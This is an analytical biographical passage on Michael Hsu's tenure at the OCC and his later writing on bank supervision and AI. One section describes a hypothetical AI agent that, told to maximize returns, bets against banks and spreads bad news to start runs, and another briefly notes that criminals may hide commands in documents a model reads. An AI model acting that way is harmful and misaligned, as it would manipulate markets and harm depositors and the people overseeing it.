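Shortly before the failures, Hsu had been concentrating on much larger banks. In *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*, a January 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, Hsu (2023) noted that the combined assets of the five largest American banks had grown in twenty years from roughly $3 trillion to over $12 trillion. He argued that any group of executives can manage only so much, and that a bank beyond that limit will keep having control failures however good its leaders are. In his view, replacing those leaders or hiring more compliance staff would do little, and the effective remedy was to make the bank simpler, for example by selling some of its businesses.

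Hsu described several warning signs. Executives often judge problems by percentages, so one that harms a fixed number of customers looks half as serious once the bank has doubled in size. They may also blame an incident on one bad employee without checking whether other units have the same weakness. If examiners regularly find more problems than the bank's own risk managers and auditors do, the bank may have come to depend on the examiners. Hsu had met senior bankers who rolled their eyes at examiners' findings. He also warned that merged banks sometimes stitch their computer systems together and leave staff to work around the faults.

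A bank with these symptoms might be too big to manage, or it might just have poor managers. Hsu proposed to find out by escalating in four steps:

1. Examiners privately notify the bank of a "matter requiring attention". Most banks fix the problem at this stage.
2. The OCC issues a public order that courts can enforce, sometimes with a fine.
3. The OCC restricts the bank's growth, its activities or its payments to shareholders.
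4. The OCC makes the bank sell businesses or close them.

A bank that reached the last step would have missed several chances to fix itself, and Hsu would have treated that as evidence that nobody could manage it. He considered forced sales practical because the largest banks' living wills already had to identify businesses they could sell quickly. In May 2023 the OCC added to its enforcement manual a policy on banks with persistent weaknesses.

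This reasoning has a gap, since a bank of manageable size could also fail at every step if its executives were stubborn. Hsu's best reply would be that the threat of a forced sale helps separate the two cases, because it gives stubborn executives a strong reason to change, while executives who cannot control the bank will fail anyway.

The OCC took the third step with TD Bank. On October 10, 2024, it fined the Canadian group's two American banks $450 million for failures in their controls against money laundering and barred them from growing beyond their combined $434 billion in assets. It could also order them to shrink by up to 7 percent if they missed their deadlines. TD's American business pleaded guilty to federal charges the same day. The case shows that Hsu was willing to limit a large bank's growth, but the OCC announced the fine and the limit together, with no public interval for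 the repairs he had described at Brookings. The second step can also take years. A July 2022 order against Bank of America lasted until June 2026, according to Traders Union. The OCC did not break up a large bank during Hsu's term.

The 2023 failures drew Hsu's attention to large banks just below the G-SIBs. In his Frankfurt speech of September 2024, he suggested that American agencies consider formally identifying domestic systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the national economy even if it did not threaten the world's. He expected the combined assets of large American banks to reach perhaps $26 trillion within ten years, and worried that rules and supervision for those below the G-SIBs were too light. He argued that the label would make clear what was at stake in supervising them weakly. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, was not a G-SIB, but the government had to take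 emergency measures when it failed. One objection is that creditors might take such a label as a promise of rescue and lend to the bank at too low a rate.

### Mergers

Hsu first became involved in merger policy through a dispute at the FDIC. In December 2021, he and two Democrats on its board voted to ask the public how regulators should change their review of bank mergers. The chair, Jelena McWilliams, said the members could not take such a vote without her, and at the end of the month she announced her resignation.

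His position on mergers was more moderate than this episode suggests. He told American Banker in 2023 that regulators should allow healthy mergers and prohibit unhealthy ones. He considered a merger healthy if it was good for competition, communities and the safety of banks and the financial system, and he thought the methods for judging this, many of them from the 1990s, were out of date. He opposed a ban on all mergers of large banks because it would protect the few giants from new competitors. But a merger that creates a competitor may also create another bank that is too big to manage, and he admitted that it would be hard to avoid both dangers.

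Two decisions tested this view. The first was on the merger of New York Community Bank with Flagstar, which the banks had proposed in April 2021. After a year without a decision from the FDIC, they restructured the deal so that the OCC would decide instead. Banking Dive cited an earlier report in which an anonymous FDIC source said "no one" there had been comfortable recommending approval. The OCC approved the merger in December 2022. In March 2023 the combined bank took over assets from the failed Signature Bank, and ten months later it was in crisis itself.

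In April 2024 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, demanded an explanation from Hsu. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) accused the OCC of neglecting the bank's risks until it was in a financial spiral. It is hard to say how much the merger contributed to the bank's troubles, because the bank's exposure to apartment buildings, one of the FDIC's concerns, predated the deal. Even so, the OCC should have been especially careful, because the banks had moved the decision to a different regulator and got the answer they wanted.

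The other decision came on May 1, 2023, when Hsu let JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, buy First Republic. Warren objected that the purchase made JPMorgan about $200 billion larger. Hsu told American Banker that financial stability had to come "number one, number two and number three" when a large bank was failing, though he agreed that the biggest banks already held too much of the industry. The decision was awkward because he had warned about unmanageable banks less than four months earlier. But that warning concerned problems that grow slowly over years, and First Republic needed a buyer within days. Warren's opposition to Hsu over mergers also made it significantly harder for the White House to nominate him as permanent Comptroller, according to American Banker's *Warren takes aim at Biden administration, OCC's Hsu over bank mergers*.

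For decades, the OCC had automatically approved some merger applications if it had not acted by the 15th day after public comments closed. In September 2024 it ended this practice and tightened its guidelines for reviewing mergers, Bloomberg Law reported. The new rule did not specify which large mergers to refuse. Warren continued to press regulators that December, when Capital One was planning to buy the card company Discover. She wrote to the OCC and the Fed that judging the deal by the old merger guidelines would be "regulatory malfeasance", according to Banking Dive.

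### The capital proposal

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. In July 2023 the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC proposed higher capital requirements for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, to complete the international reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. They estimated that the proposal would raise requirements by about 16 percent overall. In his American Banker interview that month, Hsu compared capital rules to building codes. He said a skyscraper needs a stricter code than a family house, but both have to survive bad weather.

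Banks replied that the increase in capital requirements would make loans more expensive and push lending toward less regulated firms, and that the agencies had not justified their numbers. Some observers added that a lack of capital had not caused that spring's bank failures. Hsu said he would not tie the requirements closely to recent events, because the requirements would take years to come fully into force and had to work in good times and bad. In September 2024 Barr outlined a milder version, with an increase of about 9 percent for the largest banks. The agencies had not finished it when Donald Trump won the November election, and they put it on hold.

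Warren thought Hsu had been too cautious with banks. Shayna Olesiuk of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, told Bloomberg Law that the OCC was identifying dangerous risks but "isn't taking the next steps to finalize the stronger capital rules". This is only partly fair to Hsu, because the capital rule needed the agreement of three agencies and the Fed had at least as much to do with its delay. The critics have a stronger case on mergers, because the OCC could have refused New York Community Bank on its own authority.

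Hsu told American Banker that chief executives of some large banks had begun asking for a final decision on capital so they could move on. He warned in Bloomberg Law that other countries might neglect their own standards if the United States did not take capital and liquidity seriously. His manner drew more favorable assessments than his rulemaking. Mayra Rodríguez Valladares, a financial consultant, described him as "more transparent" and more willing to deal with the press and the public. He had also visited around 30 OCC field offices to talk with examiners, bankers and community leaders.

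### Synapse and artificial intelligence

Synapse was a technology company that connected roughly 100 consumer finance apps with four banks. When it went bankrupt in 2024, customers of the apps lost access to more than $100 million in deposits, according to Hsu. Many people had assumed that an app offering an account was as safe as a bank. Hsu told American Banker that Synapse had lacked a clear division between the bank's responsibilities and the nonbank's. As an FDIC board member, he had worked on a stricter rule against firms that misuse the agency's logo to appear insured. The three agencies issued guidance on banks' outside partners in 2023 and asked for public comments on partnerships with technology firms in July 2024. These steps put more responsibility on banks, but the agencies had not written a binding rule on such partnerships when Hsu left.

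He saw a similar problem of responsibility in artificial intelligence. According to Orrick (2023), he called alignment the core challenge in June 2023 because systems built to learn may not do what their programmers intended. A year later, Hsu (2024) set out AI's risks to financial stability in *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*. He described AI as a weapon that helps criminals imitate voices, attack computer systems and spread false news, and as a tool that becomes dangerous when competition makes banks adopt it faster than they can build controls.

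Hsu expected AI to develop as electronic trading had. Computers first gave traders information (input), then helped them act faster (co-pilot), and finally traded under programmed instructions (agent). The risks of weak controls rise steeply from one stage to the next, so he wanted banks to set up gates between the stages and pass each one only after establishing proper controls and deciding who was accountable. He imagined an AI agent that, told to maximize stock returns, bets against several banks and then spreads bad news to start runs on them.

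Hsu cited Air Canada to show how hard accountability can be. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a refund. Hsu noted that the company behind the underlying model could fix such errors far more easily than the airline could. He proposed a shared responsibility model, like the one in cloud computing, dividing duties among the providers of the infrastructure, the model and the application. He doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone could enforce it, and suggested industry bodies or shared liability for customers' losses. His principle that responsibility should follow capability is sensible, but it also applies to the airline, which chose to put the chatbot in front of customers.

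In January 2025 American Banker asked Hsu whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about AI in banking. He called himself an optimist with "healthy paranoia" and said he was "also really scared about what it can do".

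## Departure, policy reversals and later work, 2025–2026

Hsu stayed in office for three weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. On Friday, February 7, the new administration announced that Rodney Hood would replace him the following Monday. Hood had led the National Credit Union Administration during Trump's first term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acted under section 4, as Yellen had in 2021, according to the OCC's *Rodney E. Hood Announced as Acting Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). American Banker's *Ex-NCUA Chair Rodney Hood tapped to lead OCC* noted that Bessent technically chose Hood as First Deputy Comptroller.

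Hsu had been appointed without a Senate vote, and the same procedure let Bessent replace him. A confirmed Comptroller has a five-year term, and a president who ends it early must give the Senate reasons. Hsu had no term, so Bessent did not have to explain the decision to anyone. Confirmation would probably not have kept Hsu in office under Trump, but Trump would have had to give the Senate reasons for removing him. House Republicans had objected in 2022 to how long a section 4 appointee could serve, but Hood left too soon to revive that dispute.

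Trump nominated Jonathan Gould as Comptroller the day after Hsu left. The Senate confirmed Gould on July 10, and he took office on July 15, according to the OCC (2025). He was the agency's chief counsel from 2018 to 2021, so he knew the policies Hsu had set aside. He was the first confirmed Comptroller since Otting left in 2020, as Hood noted in an OCC (2025) statement. Hsu had run the agency for nearly three quarters of the time in between.

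Trump's transition team had considered merging the bank regulators. Shortly before he left, Hsu told American Banker that the country has several regulators because banks can choose between state and national charters and among different corporate structures. Having fewer agencies, he said, would mean removing some of those choices. He was open to discussing that but warned against "breaking eggs for the sake of breaking eggs". He didn't mention that banks can use these choices to change regulators, as in the New York Community Bank merger. In June 2025 he joined a Brookings panel on how regulators cooperate (Brookings, 2025).

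### What his successors reversed

How fast Hsu's policies disappeared depended largely on their legal form. Hood could undo some of them in his first weeks because they had never been rules. He withdrew the OCC from the international climate network on February 11, 2025. On March 7, the OCC issued Interpretive Letter 1183, which ended the requirement that banks get a written non-objection before starting crypto business. Because that requirement came from a 2021 letter, the OCC could remove it by letter, without public comment. Examiners can still criticize how a bank handles crypto.

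The climate guidance took slightly longer to reverse because three agencies had issued it. The OCC withdrew from the principles for large banks on March 31, 2025, and all three agencies rescinded them on October 16. Hsu had used guidance and letters partly because they let him act quickly, which also let his successors reverse them quickly.

The 2024 merger policy included a formal rule, so the OCC needed another rule to undo it. On May 8, 2025, it issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The new rule restored automatic approval for some applications and withdrew Hsu's guidelines. Congress then passed a resolution against the 2024 rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump signed it on June 20. The Act prevents the OCC from reissuing the 2024 rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorizes it. A future Comptroller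 would therefore find this fairly modest procedural change one of the hardest of Hsu's measures to restore, although the OCC can still examine individual mergers closely.

Reversing the 2023 Community Reinvestment Act rule, which Hsu helped write, required more work because all three agencies had issued it. In July 2025 they proposed rescinding it and returning to the 1995 framework, which Hsu had earlier restored by repealing his predecessor's rule. The proposal changed little for banks at the time because a court had already blocked the 2023 rule.

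The agencies had never finished the 2023 capital proposal, so Hsu's successors could drop it and write another without having to repeal a rule. In November 2025 they finalized a reduction in a separate requirement, which limits how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital. Hsu has warned his successors against cutting bank capital and neglecting the interest rate risks that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank, according to Central Banking's *Former OCC chief on the sting of peeling the Basel III ‘onion’*.

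Federal regulators have also raised the standard examiners must meet to criticize a bank or escalate their criticism, which affects the work Hsu cared about most. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat urged regulators to scrap these policies because they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI. If examiners find it harder to make even a private criticism, they will seldom reach the later steps of Hsu's plan for banks that are too big to manage.

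### Supervision with fewer people

Since leaving office, Hsu has written mainly about AI and about how supervisors should work. In a July 2025 essay published by the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, he argued that supervision had to become ten times more effective (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). Large banks were growing much faster than the teams that supervised them, technology companies were doing more of the work of banking, and agencies were losing staff.

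Hsu blamed part of the problem on the examination, which can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. He wanted to reserve examinations for serious risks and use software to check documents and routine requirements. For problems in between, supervisors would monitor the bank's risk reports and internal audits. They would also revise their priorities continuously instead of once a year.

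He also criticized the reforms that followed 2008. Agencies such as the Fed had set up many committees to make their teams consistent, and Hsu, who had chaired one of these committees, thought this had made the teams slower and less independent. He now wanted teams with shared aims but more freedom in pursuing them, an idea he took partly from Netflix and Spotify.

Hsu wrote that supervisors could become "superintelligent" because they have access to more information about the banking system than anybody else. But by his own earlier account, a lack of information was not the main failure at Silicon Valley Bank. Better software would help examiners find problems earlier, but somebody would still have to confront the bank. His essay lists fear of making mistakes as an obstacle, which is closer to what went wrong, but he offers more on detecting problems than on overcoming that fear.

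### Fitting AI into bank controls

That September, in another essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu warned that banks were putting generative AI into the wrong categories. He compared this with the years before 2008, when investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities, from corporate bonds to complicated bundles of mortgage debt, as similarly safe, and the shared rating hid the growing risk.

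Banks have separate procedures for financial models, software and services bought from outside companies, and a chatbot can be all three. In StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026), a transcript of a podcast interview, Hsu recalled asking three banks within about a week how they handled basically the same product. One had given it to the staff who check models, another to its software department and the third to the people who oversee vendors, and each group would look for the risks it already knew.

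Hsu thought a bank could adapt its existing procedures, combine them or write new ones for AI, as long as it judged them by results and revised them often. Bankers normally think it prudent to wait before adopting a new technology, and Hsu agreed that relaxing this caution had led to bad outcomes with derivatives and crypto. But with digital banking, he thought the banks that moved too slowly had taken the greater risk. He wrote that this might already be true of AI, and by April 2026 he was saying that it was.

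This argument's weakness is that it relies on hindsight. Because digital banking succeeded, it looks like a technology banks should have adopted sooner, but promoters of crypto also told banks they would be left behind. Hsu answers that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across all of a bank's work. That is a good reason for banks to learn to use it, and he is right that they can't learn this from reports alone. It is a weaker reason to let AI make decisions about customers' money before the controls are ready.

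Hsu's most practical proposal, made in *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025), was for banks to organize the work around an AI model so that people can find and fix its errors without understanding its inner workings. When a conventional risk model fails, staff can trace the error to a faulty part, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a large language model. The paper was one of three winners at DC Fintech Week, a financial technology conference, in October 2025.

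A shorter version, Hsu's *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, gives an example from money laundering controls. A bank would give a model ten smaller tasks instead of asking it whether a payment is suspicious. The model would first receive the relevant rules, then summarize the payment and mark each item on a list of warning signs as true or false. It would then score the risk, suggest innocent and criminal explanations, identify missing information about the customer and draft a report. Finally, it would recommend filing the report, not filing it or passing the case to someone else. Compliance staff would write all the instructions, so if the result was wrong, they could find the step that failed and rewrite it.

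Hsu also suggested reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but he acknowledged that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In that case, correcting a faulty step in the written reasoning might not prevent the same mistake. The ten-step method is more convincing because staff can check each result against the bank's own records, regardless of how the model produced it. Hsu conceded that long chains of instructions can become fragile and that criminals may hide commands in the documents a model reads.

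By 2026 he was more concerned with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Banks often require a person to approve an agent's actions. Hsu said in the podcast that people soon click "yes" without thinking, so the approvals give only an appearance of oversight. He preferred to build limits into the system, including on which information and tools an agent can use, and to have other agents check its work continuously. His example was a company, described by the programmer Simon Willison, where people neither write nor review the code. One such company is weak evidence that the method would work at a bank, and agents built on the same model may miss the same errors. Hsu did say the method has to be "done right" and the checking would be expensive.

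He had also started building tools himself, although he is not a programmer. While listening to a speech in India about payment scams, he used Anthropic's model Claude to plan an agent that would pose as a customer on thousands of websites and look for fraud. Another prototype warns officials drafting a regulation when a similar requirement already exists elsewhere. Hsu recalled that the Fed had taken several years to sort through the duties it had placed on bank boards, and he thought AI could do much of that work quickly.

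In April 2026 the federal agencies revised their guidance on financial models and excluded generative AI and agents as too new. Hsu thought the earlier guidance was a poor fit for AI, but the exclusion left banks unsure what to do instead. He wanted banks to set credible standards before an accident led regulators to impose clumsy ones. Banks had set similar standards after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly brought down the financial system in 1998. They wrote detailed practices for measuring their exposure to trading partners, and regulators largely adopted them.

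Hsu now co-chairs a group that is attempting this at MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops tests for AI systems. Several banks belong to it. In July 2026 the group told the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that banks cannot easily compare the evidence different suppliers offer about their agents. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) calls for common tests, each limited to a particular use and set of permitted actions. It also recommends that regulators lend staff to AI companies to give those staff experience. This could make them better examiners, but it could also bring them too close to companies whose products they must judge.

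On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence" in ordinary business (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). With this framework the agency, led by a Comptroller who had reversed much of Hsu's other work, began to address the gap left in April.

### Venture capital and the revolving door

Hsu told American Banker in January 2025 that he was "committed to serving the public" but had not decided how. That December he became a venture partner at Core Innovation Capital, a firm that invests in financial technology companies. He had probably worked with the firm before, since an undated speaker biography, Leigh Bureau's *Michael Hsu*, calls him an advisor to it. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' moves into business, criticized the new job in The American Prospect's *Another Biden Financial Regulator Spins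 Through the Revolving Door* (2025).

He also holds several other positions. The fullest list is in a 2026 conference biography from OSFF London, a forum on open-source software in finance. The dates below show when each role was on record, but the role may have begun earlier.

| Organization | Role | On record by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen Institute | Fellow | July 2025 | Systemic Risk Centre |
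| Core Innovation Capital | Venture partner | December 2025 | The American Prospect |
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Fellow | April 2026 | StationLM |
| MLCommons Financial Services Working Group | Co-chair | July 2026 | MLCommons |
| Stripe, a payments company | Policy advisor | 2026 | OSFF London |
| FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance | Executive advisor | 2026 | OSFF London |

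The OSFF London biography also calls Hsu a policy advisor to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. This page is the only source for that claim. Another 2026 biography, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Michael Hsu*, says that he advises "a range of companies" but does not name Anthropic, Stripe or FINOS. The timing of any Anthropic role matters because he recommended the company's published principles for Claude in the April podcast. It is unclear whether he was already advising Anthropic then.

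The Revolving Door Project's criticism begins with Core's investments. The Federal Trade Commission had sued Brigit, a cash-advance app in the portfolio, over its advertising, fees and cancellation process. Customers of Klover, another portfolio company, had brought a class action alleging charges equivalent to as much as 1,000 percent interest. The crypto company Ripple had settled a long case with the SEC in 2025. The Project says the OCC had also taken action against companies in the portfolio, but none of its examples is an OCC case.

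Ripple also received OCC approval for a trust bank charter one day after Core announced Hsu's appointment. The timing, which the critics called poetic, is poor evidence that Hsu influenced the decision. Reviewing a charter application takes months, and the OCC approved applications from four other crypto firms in the same week. Its new leaders favored such charters without any encouragement from Hsu. The article reports no contact between him and the agency about Ripple.

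The critics worry more broadly that former regulators bring their new employers inside knowledge and friendly access to old colleagues. Hsu's own account supports the claim about knowledge. He advises company founders on regulatory strategy and on how policy may change, according to PYMNTS's *Former OCC Director Michael Hsu Takes a Seat at the Venture Table*. The claim about access is an inference. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but they can still advise a company behind the scenes. For Hsu, the ban would have run until February 2026.

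Hsu told PYMNTS that he wanted to work with the people building financial technology. "I don't want to be in an ivory tower writing papers about it," he said. He compared regulation to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster safely, and said he would avoid companies doing "wacky stuff". He also predicted that finance would be "tokenized", meaning people would hold and trade assets as digital tokens. His emphasis had changed since 2021, when he warned the crypto industry about fool's gold, though he had never ruled out useful applications.

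His explanation is plausible and fits the time he has spent building tools. But he still has a conflict of interest, because he now has a professional stake in companies whose success depends partly on rules he publicly discusses. He could reduce it by disclosing his relevant business ties whenever he comments on those rules. The biography published with his September 2025 essay said only that he advised "central banks, companies, and non-profits".
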